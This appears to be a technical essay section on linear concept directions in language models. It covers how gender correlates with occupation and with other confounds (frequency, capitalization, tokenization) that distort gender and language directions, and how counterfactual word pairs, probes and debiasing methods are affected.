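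For the third definition, it matters whether gender is a property of the person or of the word. Suppose the context makes it equally likely that the friend is a man or a woman, and a switch to French produces "ami" half the time and "amie" half the time. The switch doesn't change gender if gender is a property of the person, but if it is a property of the word, the switch raises the probability of a gendered word from zero to one. A real model would probably produce "ami" more often, because French speakers conventionally use the masculine for a friend of unspecified sex.

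The problem is specific to English. German has "Freund" and "Freundin" where French has "ami" and "amie", so all four combinations of gender and language exist for this meaning. Park and colleagues use "ami" and "Freund" as one of their pairs for French ⇒ German. But German capitalizes its nouns, so standard German has no "freund", and language is not separable from capitalization for this word. Park and colleagues found that their capitalization direction was noticeably non-orthogonal to every language direction except French ⇒ Spanish, and suggested that these spelling rules might be the reason.

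Separability therefore depends on the words as well as the concepts. Gender and English ⇒ French are separable in words for monarchs but not in words for friends. If a direction is averaged over both kinds of word, the average includes some pairs in which changing the language also specifies a gender.

### A parallelogram follows from exact directions

Even when all four words exist, Park and colleagues' definitions have a consequence for their vectors that the original paper does not mention. What follows is a derivation from those definitions. Suppose that gender and language both have exact directions, γ̄_G and γ̄_L, and that neither is a multiple of the other. By the definition of a concept direction, there are positive scales *a*, *a′*, *b* and *b′* such that

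γ("queen") − γ("king") = *a* γ̄_G

γ("reine") − γ("roi") = *a′* γ̄_G

γ("roi") − γ("king") = *b* γ̄_L

γ("reine") − γ("queen") = *b′* γ̄_L

We can get from "king" to "reine" by way of "queen" or by way of "roi", and both routes must give the same total:

*a* γ̄_G + *b′* γ̄_L = *b* γ̄_L + *a′* γ̄_G

(*a* − *a′*) γ̄_G = (*b* − *b′*) γ̄_L

Since neither direction is a multiple of the other, both sides must be zero, so *a* = *a′* and *b* = *b′*. The four vectors form a parallelogram. The difference between "queen" and "king" has the same length as the difference between "reine" and "roi", as well as the same direction. We can also write the result as a single equation, in which the first value is gender and the second is language:

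γ(*Y*(1,1)) − γ(*Y*(1,0)) − γ(*Y*(0,1)) + γ(*Y*(0,0)) = 0

The left side is the interaction term, which measures how much the effect of changing one concept depends on the value of the other. English uses "friend" for both genders, so in this example the term reduces to γ("amie") − γ("ami"), which is zero only if the model gives the two French words the same vector.

In the toy model from the first section, "king" is at (2, 2), "queen" at (2, 5) and "roi" at (5, 2), so "reine" has to be at (5, 5). If it were at (5, 6), the gender differences would be (0, 3) and (0, 4), which are parallel, as the definition of a gender direction requires. But the language differences would be (3, 0) and (3, 1), which are not parallel, so language would have no direction. The interaction term would be (0, 1).

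After their measurement theorem, Park and colleagues remark that the scale may differ between the pair "king" and "queen" and the pair "roi" and "reine". It can differ if gender is the only concept with an exact direction. But if language has one too, the scales must be equal, at least in their framework, where the directions of separable concepts are orthogonal and so cannot be multiples of each other. The example therefore does not fit the rest of the theory, but the theorem still holds because it concerns one concept at a time.

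Equal scales would help Park and colleagues, since the stronger theorem in their workshop slides assumes that scales are equal. But scales can differ between pairs that no other exact direction connects. In the toy model, the gender scale is 2 for "man" and "woman" and 3 for "king" and "queen". These scales can differ only because royalty has no direction in the model. "King" minus "man" is (1, 1) and "queen" minus "woman" is (1, 2), which are not parallel.

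### Same direction, or same difference?

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, reached the parallelogram a different way. They split any set of vectors for "woman", "man", "queen" and "king" into an average, a part for gender, a part for royalty and a part for the interaction, which equals the interaction term divided by four, up to sign. The analogy holds if and only if the interaction part is zero. They stress that the difference between "queen" and "woman" must equal the difference between "king" and "man", not just share its direction.

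Sonthalia and colleagues make the same distinction. They call a concept directionally linear if its differences share a direction and additively linear if its differences are equal, and they treat directional linearity as the weaker property. By the derivation above, the two properties coincide when several concepts are exactly linear, their directions are independent and every combination of values exists. The distinction still matters for real models, where the differences only approximately share a direction. High cosine similarity between differences is the usual evidence for a shared direction, but it does not show that the differences are equal.

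In a parallelogram, opposite sides have the same length and direction. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) notes that for word vectors in more than two dimensions, equal lengths are necessary but not sufficient. For example, folding a paper parallelogram along a diagonal leaves its opposite sides equal in length but no longer parallel. The interaction term accounts for both length and direction. Any invertible linear change of coordinates keeps a parallelogram a parallelogram, though it may not preserve right angles. Whether the term is zero therefore does not depend on the choice of inner product, but the size of a nonzero term does.

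In some settings, a real model's vector for a combination of concepts is fairly close to the sum of vectors for the individual concepts. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, took CLIP's vectors for captions that combine an attribute with an object, and replaced each one with the sum of an average vector for its attribute and one for its object. On the MIT-States dataset, this reduced 28,175 vectors to 360 and raised CLIP's accuracy in choosing the right combination for an image from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. The sums evidently keep most of the information that CLIP needs for this task, but with accuracies this low, they could also be missing a good deal.

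Colours and objects can be combined freely, but "green" and "house" interact. "A green house" suggests a greenhouse, so "green" contributes something different here than it does in "a green bike". When Trager and colleagues generated images from the sum of the average vectors instead of the vector for the phrase, "green" went back to meaning the colour.

Parallelograms could result from a limited number of dimensions as well as from the independence of two concepts. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers four entities that differ in two features, whether they are writers and whether they are published. If the entities' vectors have the minimum number of dimensions needed to read out both features exactly, they must form a parallelogram, but with more dimensions they need not.

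For a language model, an exact parallelogram would also restrict what the model can predict. Taking the dot product of the interaction term with a context embedding gives

log [P("reine" | *x*) P("king" | *x*) / (P("queen" | *x*) P("roi" | *x*))] = λ(*x*)·(interaction term)

If the interaction term is zero, gender and language are independent among these four words in every context. Trager and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also prove a converse, that the interaction term must be zero if the independence holds in enough contexts for the context embeddings to span the whole space.

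But in some contexts, gender and language should depend on each other. A language worksheet might ask for either the English for *rey* or the French for *reina*, the Spanish words for king and queen. The correct answers are "king" and "reine". A good model might give each of them 45% and leave 5% each for "queen" and "roi", which makes the left side of the equation log 81, or about 4.4. With an exact parallelogram, the left side would be zero, and if "king" and "reine" were equally likely, neither could have a probability above 25%. A model that completes this worksheet well must therefore have a non-zero interaction term, so gender and language cannot both have exact directions in that model, even though all four words exist.

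## Correlated but separable concepts: gender and occupation

In the worksheet example, gender and language depended on each other in a single context. Gender and occupation depend on each other in much of a language model's training text, because most nurses are women and most engineers are men. Unlike French and Russian, which exclude each other, gender and occupation are still separable, because people can write about male nurses and female engineers.

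In English, some combinations of gender and occupation need more than one word. "Waiter", "waitress", "actor" and "actress" cover two genders and two occupations, but "nurse" and "engineer", like "friend", apply to both genders. Sentences such as "He is a nurse" and "She is an engineer" express both gender and occupation.

A correlation can be strong enough to hide the difference between two separable concepts. If every nurse in a collection of texts were a woman and every engineer a man, no calculation on those texts could distinguish gender from occupation. The concepts would still be separable, and we could begin to distinguish them by adding a few sentences about male nurses.

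### Two hundred nurses and engineers

Suppose a collection has one passage about each of 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and one about each of 100 engineers, 15 of them women. Suppose also that a passage's vector is a base vector *b*, plus a gender vector *g* if the person is a woman, plus an occupation vector *o* if the person is a nurse.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 90 | 10 |
| Engineers | 15 | 85 |
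| Share who are nurses | 90/105 = 0.857 | 10/95 = 0.105 |

The difference in means between women and men is then

(*b* + *g* + 0.857 *o*) − (*b* + 0.105 *o*) = *g* + 0.752 *o*

So the supposed gender vector contains about three quarters of the vector that turns an engineer into a nurse. Collecting more passages in the same proportions would not change this. Likewise, the average for nurses minus the average for engineers is *o* + 0.75 *g*, because 90% of the nurses and 15% of the engineers are women.

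If *g* and *o* are orthogonal and equally long, the difference in means has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with *g*. If we use dot products with this difference as scores and set the male engineer's score to 0, a male nurse scores 0.75, a female engineer 1 and a female nurse 1.75. Both women still score higher than both men, but if *o* were 20% longer than *g*, the male nurse would score 1.08 and be ranked as more feminine than the female engineer.

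Balancing the sets by occupation removes the extra term. One way is to subtract the men's average from the women's within each occupation, which gives *g* both times, and then average the two results. Another is to keep 10 women and 10 men among the nurses, and 15 of each among the engineers. Both groups are then 40% nurses, so *o* cancels. The first method uses all 200 passages, though its result for nurses is based on only 10 men, while the second discards 150 passages.

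Balancing gives exactly *g* here because the example adds gender and occupation. If passages about female nurses had an extra component *i* of their own, the first method would give *g* + 0.5 *i* and the second *g* + 0.4 *i*. Both methods would still remove the occupation term, but the gender vector would depend on the mix of occupations. Balancing by occupation also doesn't remove other differences between the passages, such as the people's ages.

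### Why a probe learns occupation too

A probe trained on the same passages is instead trained to predict gender as accurately as possible. A clear "she" or "he" makes occupation unnecessary for this, but many passages leave gender unstated, and occupation is then the best clue available. The odds that the person is a woman are 9 to 1 for a nurse and 15 to 85 for an engineer. In log-odds these are 2.20 and −1.73, so the best probe gives "nurse rather than engineer" a weight of 3.93, the difference between them.

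When there is some evidence of gender, the probe should combine it with the occupation. Suppose a passage about a nurse mentions a first name that is five times as common among men as among women. The odds that the nurse is a woman are 9 to 5, a probability of 64%. For an engineer with the same name, the probability is about 3%. A probe that outputs "woman" for the nurse makes the best use of its training data, but it is a poor measure of what the passage itself indicates about gender.

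Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, found this pattern in six open models. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so random guessing scores 0.5. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", gender probes scored 1.000 in every model. When only 30% of the sentences indicated gender, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.72, close to the theoretical maximum of about 0.755 for that case.

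They then made gender in the training data correlate with whether a sentence was about a profession or a personal trait, and tested the probe on balanced data. A correlation of 0.8 lowered the AUC from 0.699 to 0.615. When every sentence indicated gender, the correlation had no visible effect, which is what we would expect if probes use context only when evidence of gender is missing. The size of the drop is uncertain because they tried each correlation level with only one random sample, and a correlation of 0.2 gave a higher AUC than no correlation.

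### One entry per word

Park and colleagues assume independence for their causal inner product only over words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. They note that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text.

French job titles illustrate the distinction. A nurse is an "infirmière" or an "infirmier", and an engineer is an "ingénieure" or an "ingénieur". If we draw a title from text about the 200 people above, learning that it is feminine raises the chance that it refers to a nurse from 50% to 86%. If we instead draw from a list of these four words, the chance stays at 50%.

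Park and colleagues assume that λ̄_G·γ and λ̄_O·γ, the gender and occupation readings of a random token's unembedding vector γ, are independent, although their proof needs only that they be uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

For gendered job titles, this is plausible when the vocabulary contains a full set. But word frequency affects which titles the vocabulary contains, because tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones. If a tokenizer split "ingénieure" and kept the other three titles, the only feminine title left would refer to a nurse, and gender would again be correlated with occupation.

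The English word "nurse" is gender-neutral by definition, but the assumption is about its vector, which may still have a feminine reading. A check over the whole vocabulary could easily miss this. Suppose 100 of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens are job titles, and each title's gender and occupation readings are both two standard deviations from the average, with feminine readings always paired with nurse-like ones. Each title then contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the sum behind the correlation, so all 100 add only 400/32,000 = 0.0125 to the correlation across the vocabulary. The assumption could therefore hold almost exactly for the vocabulary as a whole even if it fails badly for job titles.

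Park and colleagues checked the assumption for gender and English ⇒ French across the whole vocabulary and found the readings uncorrelated. None of their 27 concepts is an occupation, so their results don't answer the question about job titles.

### A form with the gender left blank

Correlation does more damage to the definition of a concept direction itself. The following argument uses only the measurement theorem. Suppose that the four French titles are single tokens, and that the context is a form that asks for a profession and gives no hint of the person's gender. If these are the only possible answers, a model that has learned the proportions in the example should predict:

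| | Feminine title | Masculine title | Log-odds, feminine over masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 45% | 5% | 2.20 |
| Engineer | 7.5% | 42.5% | −1.73 |

If gender had an exact direction γ̄, then by the measurement theorem both log-odds would be positive multiples of λ(*x*)·γ̄ and would have the same sign. Here they have opposite signs, so this one context is enough to show that gender has no exact direction in this model. The concepts are still separable, because all four words exist. A direction averaged over many pairs may be a useful approximation, but in this context it must give the wrong sign for one of the two occupations.

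A clean steering vector could still exist, but it could change the overall probability of the other concept, as with the words for monarchs. If it triples the odds of the feminine title in both rows without changing the odds of nurse over engineer within either gender, the chance of a nurse rises from 50% to 68%. So an increase in nurses after steering towards the feminine is not enough to show that the steering vector contains occupation, and a fair test compares occupations within each gender.

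### Gender directions in word vectors

Balanced sets remove the correlation between gender and occupation from the examples being averaged, but not from their vectors, which the model learned from correlated text. Suppose training has given "she" a small nurse component, so that "she" minus "he" is *g* + 0.2 *o*. Each comparison of a woman with a man in the same occupation could then also contain 0.2 *o*, which averaging over occupations would not remove. This objection applies to both word pairs and passages. Research on older word vectors, which have one fixed vector per word, shows how extensive such associations can be.

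Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News. They subtracted the vectors within each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and defined the gender direction as the line along which the differences varied most. No pair named an occupation, yet when they placed occupations on the line from "he" to "she", the most feminine were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the most masculine were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". These positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

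Most occupation vectors aligned only weakly with the gender direction. The average absolute cosine similarity across 327 occupations was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 expected for random directions in 300 dimensions. The vectors also did not simply reflect which words appear next to each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what is unusual, but the vector for "nurse" was closer to "female".

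To remove the association, they subtracted from each word vector *w* its component along the gender direction, a unit vector *g*:

*w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*g*) *g*

They rescaled the result to length 1 and exempted words such as "queen" that are gendered by definition. Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated "she"–"he" analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0%. The feminine counterpart of "doctor" was "nurse" with the original vectors and "physician" with the new ones.

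Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that such a subtraction is equivalent to training on a corpus without that association, but only for the word pairs used. Their theorem covers methods, such as skip-gram, whose vectors implicitly encode a table of how strongly words co-occur. In an idealized case, the table's entry for two words is proportional to the dot product of their vectors. A word then has equal entries for "man" and "woman" exactly when its dot product with "man" minus "woman" is zero, which the subtraction achieves. If "policewoman" minus "policeman" points in a different direction, the word can keep an association with that pair.

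Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared each word's gender association in Wikipedia with its association in skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. For "nurse" it went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors, where negative numbers are feminine. "Architect" went from slightly feminine in the text to masculine in the vectors. Across 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average strength of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while for 200 randomly chosen neutral words it barely changed. The vectors therefore exaggerated some correlations in the text. The researchers attribute this to indirect similarity, since words that share many neighbours end up close together even if they seldom occur together.

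The same indirect similarity limits what subtraction can do. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words in the original Google News vectors, leaving out words gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm split them into two groups that matched their original lean with 99.9% accuracy before the subtraction and 92.5% after it. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly leaning words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the subtraction, down from 98.3%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

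Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the subtraction mostly hides bias. This is the right conclusion for someone who wants a fair system for screening job applicants, because the system can still learn to favour words that typically describe men. But it doesn't show that the gender direction was wrong. If we delete gender completely from the vectors of the 200 nurses and engineers, leaving only occupation, we can still guess "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every engineer and be right for 175 of the 200 (87.5%). Correlation alone would let us recover some gender, so we cannot tell from these experiments how much of the remaining signal is gender and how much is occupation, sport or fashion.

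*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* makes this point with grammatical number. In its toy example, a model uses the verb "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. If number is erased from the vectors, it can still always be inferred from the verb, so erasing all information about number requires erasing the verb too. The paper's solution is again balancing, but of parts of vectors instead of passages. It scores an erasure on artificial vectors that combine each number with each verb, regardless of how often they occur together in text.

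The older results support the objection more clearly for occupation directions than for gender directions. "Nurse" minus "engineer" contains gender if "nurse" leans feminine, and English has no second pair of single words to balance it. It is harder to tell whether "she" minus "he" contains occupation, because its positive dot product with "nurse" could arise either from gender in "nurse" or from occupation in "she". The causal inner product settles this by convention, since it makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. Balanced pairs can thus recover gender as the model represents it, including any associations the model encodes in words like "she".

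### Gender and occupation in current models

Current models still associate gender with occupation, although they can separate the two on request. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, write short life stories about people in 15 occupations. They did this at four stages of the model's training and had a second model label each person's gender from names, titles and pronouns.

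The prompt left gender open in 9,600 stories. For each occupation, the table shows the odds that the person was a woman, relative to the odds for an artist. The regression estimates one odds ratio per occupation for all four stages.

| Occupation | Odds of a woman, relative to an artist |
|---|---|
| Secretary | 8.21 |
| Nurse | 7.40 |
| Doctor | 1.10 |
| Engineer | 0.23 |
| Mechanic | 0.016 |
| Carpenter | 0.006 |

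The odds of a woman were therefore about 32 times as high for a nurse as for an engineer. The ratio in the invented example with 200 people is 51, which is not far from the ratio for a current model.

Post-training raised the overall odds of a woman to 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage and 3.1 times after the last, but women remained least likely in the strongly male-dominated occupations. In the first stage's training data, feminine words were only 7.7% more frequent than masculine ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the shift.

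In another 9,600 stories, the prompt stated the gender, with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of stories, was the opposite gender in 5.5%, and was "none" in the rest. Some of these mismatches may be labelling errors. So the model usually writes about a female carpenter when asked to, even if it would rarely introduce one unprompted.

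These stories also show how much balancing can matter. Gadhia and colleagues measured regard, or how favourably a text portrays a person. In the base model, regard was 0.20 standard deviations higher for women than for men. Across all stages, nurses scored 0.86 above artists and mechanics 0.95 below, a gap of 1.81. If the stories had instead been about nurses and mechanics in the proportions of the earlier example, women would have scored about 0.20 + 0.75 × 1.81 = 1.56 standard deviations higher than men, with 1.36 of that coming from occupation.

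The strength of the association varies between occupations. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) gave the model Apertus-8B-Base a sentence about a named graduate who "wants to become a", and compared the continuations for typical female and male names. "Nurse" and "teacher" were prominent after female names. "Lawyer" was split almost evenly, 48.7% to 51.3%, while "doctor" leaned towards male names, 59.3% to 40.7%. These results come from one sentence, and names can suggest age or background as well as gender.

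Those studies look at what models write, while *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changed the vectors of BERT, DeepSeek and LLaMA models and applied previously trained classifiers to the results. Matching the average vectors of the two genders changed the predicted gender in at least 99.5% of cases, and another classifier still identified the profession with 78% to 84% accuracy. One might have expected many more errors about profession, because in the example with 200 people, adding the difference in means would move a male engineer three quarters of the way to being a nurse. Perhaps few of the professions had gender imbalances as large as those of nursing and engineering in the example. But a classifier's prediction can also stay the same when a vector shifts, because it remains "engineer" as long as the vector is on the engineer's side of the classifier's boundary.

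## What real word pairs change besides the target concept

Comparing women with men in the same occupation keeps differences in occupation out of a gender direction. Word pairs likewise need to match in every respect, other than the target concept, that could affect their vectors, and ordinary words rarely do. "Actor" and "actress" name the same occupation, but "actor" is probably more common, and many women in the profession call themselves actors.

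### The 27 lists

Park and colleagues used 641 pairs for their 27 concepts. The longest list, for singular and plural nouns, has 63 pairs, and the shortest, for pronouns such as "he" and "his", has 4. The male ⇒ female list has 11.

According to their appendix, 18 of the lists come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs for testing analogies (the main text says 22). They generated eight more with ChatGPT-4 and took the countries and capitals from a public file. A good analogy pair has to illustrate a relation, which is a looser requirement than differing in one respect only. The sample pair for each concept shows the problem:

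| Concept | Sample pair | Pairs | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| male ⇒ female | actor, actress | 11 | Frequency, connotation |
| frequent ⇒ infrequent | bad, terrible | 32 | Intensity |
| thing ⇒ colour | ant, black | 21 | Part of speech |
| thing ⇒ part | bus, seats | 13 | Singular to plural |
| verb ⇒ verb + "-er" | begin, beginner | 14 | Skill, since a beginner is a novice |
| adjective ⇒ adverb | according, accordingly | 18 | Meaning, since "accordingly" often means "therefore" |
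| English ⇒ French | April, avril | 46 | Capitalization |

The last column is an informal reading of the words and isn't based on measurements. Of these differences, Park and colleagues discuss only capitalization. They chose "bad" and "terrible" as a common and an uncommon synonym, but something terrible is also worse than something bad. If the rarer word is also the stronger one in most pairs on that list, steering towards rarer words would also make the text more extreme.

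It is hard to say which intervention the pair "ant" and "black" represents, because "black" is a property of the ant, not what the ant would become if we changed one of its properties.

"King" and "queen" differ in role as well as gender, though they look like a much cleaner pair. A queen may be a ruler or a ruler's wife, while a king nearly always rules. In the clean pair that Park, Nief and colleagues describe, "father" and "mother" share the attribute "parent", and the probability of "mother" is the probability of that attribute times the probability of female. They acknowledge that this factorization may not always hold in practice. For "king" and "queen" the shared attribute would have to be "monarch", which doesn't fit a king's wife. This difference in role is another informal diagnosis. Nguyen and Leng instead pointed out the difference in rank between the king and queen playing cards.

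### What averaging removes

Some of these differences matter more than others, because Park and colleagues average over all the pairs on a list. Suppose the difference vector of pair *i* has three parts:

*d*ᵢ = *t* + *c* + *n*ᵢ

Here *t* is the target concept, *c* is a confound that all the pairs share, and *n*ᵢ is noise particular to the pair. The queen's place in a deck of cards belongs to the noise, because "mother" and "father" have no such difference. If the feminine word is usually the rarer one, frequency belongs to *c*. The average over *k* pairs is

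*t* + *c* + (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ)/*k*

Suppose *t* has length 1, *c* has length 0.5 and is orthogonal to *t*, and each *n*ᵢ has length 1 and an independent random direction. The noise terms partly cancel, so their average has a length of about 1/√*k*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this average noise is nearly orthogonal to both *t* and *c*, so the tangent of the angle between the average pair difference and *t* is about √(0.25 + 1/*k*).

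| Pairs | Length of remaining noise | Angle from target, no confound | Angle from target, with confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 45° | 48° |
| 4 | 0.50 | 27° | 35° |
| 11 | 0.30 | 17° | 30° |
| 63 | 0.13 | 7° | 27° |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0° | 27° |

Using 11 pairs removes most of the noise but doesn't reduce the confound. Adding more pairs lowers the error from 30° to about 27°, but no further. Any number of confounded pairs therefore gives an estimate no better than four clean pairs would.

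The confound also raises the expected cosine similarity between two difference vectors, from about 0.50 to 0.56 in this model, so agreement among pairs is no evidence that they isolate the target.

One could reply that the list of pairs defines the concept, so any change all the pairs share is part of it. The direction would then be correct, but its label should be "male and common ⇒ female and rare" instead of "male ⇒ female".

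### Different words, different directions

Social scientists ran into this problem earlier, when they began to measure stereotypes with word vectors. They define a concept such as gender by two lists of "seed" words and check which other words lie closer to one list than to the other. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work. Some lists contained the association under study, such as a list for domestic work that included "mom" and "mum".

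Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of words matters by training word vectors on book reviews and comparing several published lists of feminine words with a vector for unpleasantness. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels but widely varying results in reviews of history and biography, so a scholar's conclusion about which genre portrays women more negatively could depend on the list. Some of this variation is expected, since one list began with "woman" and "girl" and another with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny". Antoniak and Mimno also cite an earlier study in which some sets of words produced a direction for age instead of gender.

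They then shuffled the pairs, so that each masculine word had a randomly chosen feminine partner. For the original gender pairs, one line accounted for much of the variation among the difference vectors, but after shuffling no single line stood out. For social class, with pairs such as "richest" and "poorest", the best-fitting line accounted for more of the variation after shuffling than before.

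Shuffling the pairs would not change the estimate that Park and colleagues use, because an average of differences equals a difference of averages. For example, "actress" minus "king" plus "queen" minus "actor" gives the same total as the proper pairs. Their concept direction is therefore the difference in means between two lists of words, and the pairing matters only for choosing the words on each list. Apart from the target concept, the two lists need to match only on average.

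In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) used each of the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues on its own to classify 320 professions as leaning male or female. With a measure based on the difference vector, agreement between the ten classifications was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. For example, "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man".

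Many professions lie close to the boundary, where a tiny change can reverse the result. But Zhang and colleagues also found that switching to another pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation about two thirds of the time. This is strong evidence of noise in single pairs, which averaging would reduce, but it is less informative about confounds that all ten pairs share.

Comparing two whole lists is more informative about those. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) computed one gender direction from gendered words and another from ten male and ten female first names, paired at random. The two directions had a dot product of 0.809, which is an angle of 36°. In the model above, two averages of ten clean pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. The lower figure could mean that names and nouns have different confounds, but noisier pairs would also explain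 it. For race, *Anchoring race* (2026) found that sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable directions than other categories of names, and that American names generalized less well.

The same issue arises with longer texts in work on current language models. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that contrasting prompts often differ in length and syntax as well as in the target concept. Individual word choice may matter less in longer texts. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), replacing the 30 most distinctive words on each side of a set of stories about self-preservation left the resulting vector in Qwen3-8B almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. That test does not rule out confounds in the stories' plots or style.

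Researchers also use counterfactual pairs as a standard for judging other methods. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an unsupervised technique for extracting concepts by comparing it with probes based on counterfactual text pairs. If such pairs contained a confound, a technique that reproduced it would score better for doing so.

### Frequency

Frequency is the best documented of the shared confounds. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings* that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million. They found that common words tended to look masculine when measured against such gendered words. To test whether this was a real association, they shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random, which destroys every association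 between words but keeps their frequencies, and trained new vectors. Common words still looked masculine, so frequency alone could produce the effect.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, changed the frequency of a single word. They duplicated the sentences in their corpus that contained "boy" and retrained the vectors. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, and the one between "man" and "woman" by 1.8%. The boy-girl vector's angles with other gender difference vectors also shifted more than the man-woman vector's did. This is close to a true intervention, since the duplicated sentences added no new information about boys. Some of the change may come from retraining itself, and the 1.8% is a rough guide to how much.

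Both studies used older word vectors. Park and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the same in LLaMA-2, where frequent ⇒ infrequent pairs aligned with one another better than random pairs did. But this is uncertain, because pairs such as "bad" and "terrible" also differ in intensity, which could explain the alignment.

Frequency may also reflect a word's status as the default. The masculine word is often the default, as when "actor" covers both sexes, and default words tend to be common. Matching "actor" and "actress" for frequency would not remove the difference in default status, because "actress" would still refer only to women. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for race. In three sets of word vectors, neutral everyday words lay closer to European names than to African ones.

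### Word form and the single-token rule

The form of a word also affects its vector. Using the pair "she" and "he", Zhang and colleagues found that "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. They also classified professions by gender using "gal" and "guy", then using "Gal" and "Guy", and the two classifications agreed hardly better than chance, with a score of 0.03. This may be partly because "Gal" and "Guy" are also first names.

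In the word lists of Park and colleagues, capitalization changes in opposite directions for different language pairs. "April" loses its capital in French, and "ami" gains one when it becomes "Freund" in German. These changes cannot cancel because the pairs belong to different concepts. Each language direction can therefore include a capitalization component, whose size depends on how many English months or German nouns are on its list.

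The choice of pairs also depends on the tokenizer, because both words must be single tokens. Only 5, 6 and 8 pairs remain for "un-", "-able" and "-tion", probably because LLaMA-2 splits most of the longer words they form. The lists for verb endings such as "-ing" and "-ed" have between 27 and 47 pairs. With only 5 pairs, the noise in the model above would still have a length of 0.45.

Because tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, the rule favours pairs of common words. This probably narrows the gap in frequency between the two sides, which is an advantage, but it also makes the surviving pairs unrepresentative. If feminine words in "-ess" are more likely to be split, as "princess" is, a gender direction will be estimated mostly from words such as "she" and "mother", and we cannot assume that it holds for the excluded words.

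### Remedies and what they require

The easiest remedy is to vary the pairs. A confound that affects only family words or only job titles will shrink if the list includes both, along with pronouns and names. In the model, this turns part of *c* into noise. It doesn't require knowing exactly what the confounds are, only which kinds of words are likely to have different ones. Varying the pairs doesn't reduce a confound that all kinds of words share. If the feminine word is rarer among pronouns, family words and job titles, the difference in frequency stays in the average.

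If we know what the confound is and can measure it for each pair, we can choose pairs in which it runs in opposite directions. The word counts that Valentini and colleagues give for Wikipedia make this possible for frequency:

| Pair | Masculine word | Feminine word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| brother, sister | 287,544 | 179,511 | 1.60 |
| boy, girl | 124,326 | 141,616 | 0.88 |
| male, female | 181,471 | 282,159 | 0.64 |

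The product of the three ratios is 0.90, so the differences almost cancel on a logarithmic scale. If frequency affects the vectors in proportion to its logarithm, the average of these three pairs contains almost no frequency effect. But balancing shortens the list, and three clean pairs leave noise of length 0.58 and an error of 30°, the same error as 11 confounded pairs. Balancing therefore helps only if enough pairs remain. It also requires word counts from text like the model's training data, which Wikipedia may not resemble closely.

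A researcher could also keep all the pairs and fit a straight line relating each entry of the difference vectors to the pair's frequency gap. The fitted values at a gap of zero would estimate the difference for two equally common words. This works best if the feminine word is rarer in some pairs and more common in others. If it is always rarer, the line has to extend beyond the data to reach zero, and a small error in its slope can make the estimate far off.

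The third remedy is to project the confound out of the concept direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with gender in word vectors. This leaves the list of pairs intact but requires a direction for the confound, and the pairs used to estimate that direction may have confounds of their own. For example, frequent ⇒ infrequent pairs may also differ in intensity. Even a flawed estimate could help, though. If the frequency direction is also 27° off and its error is unrelated to gender, projecting it out would reduce the error in the gender direction from 27° to 13° with unlimited pairs.

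Projection can also remove part of the target. If the true gender direction were at 60° to the frequency direction, projecting out frequency would rotate the gender direction by 30°. We would therefore have to know that the two are orthogonal, and whether they are depends on the choice of inner product.

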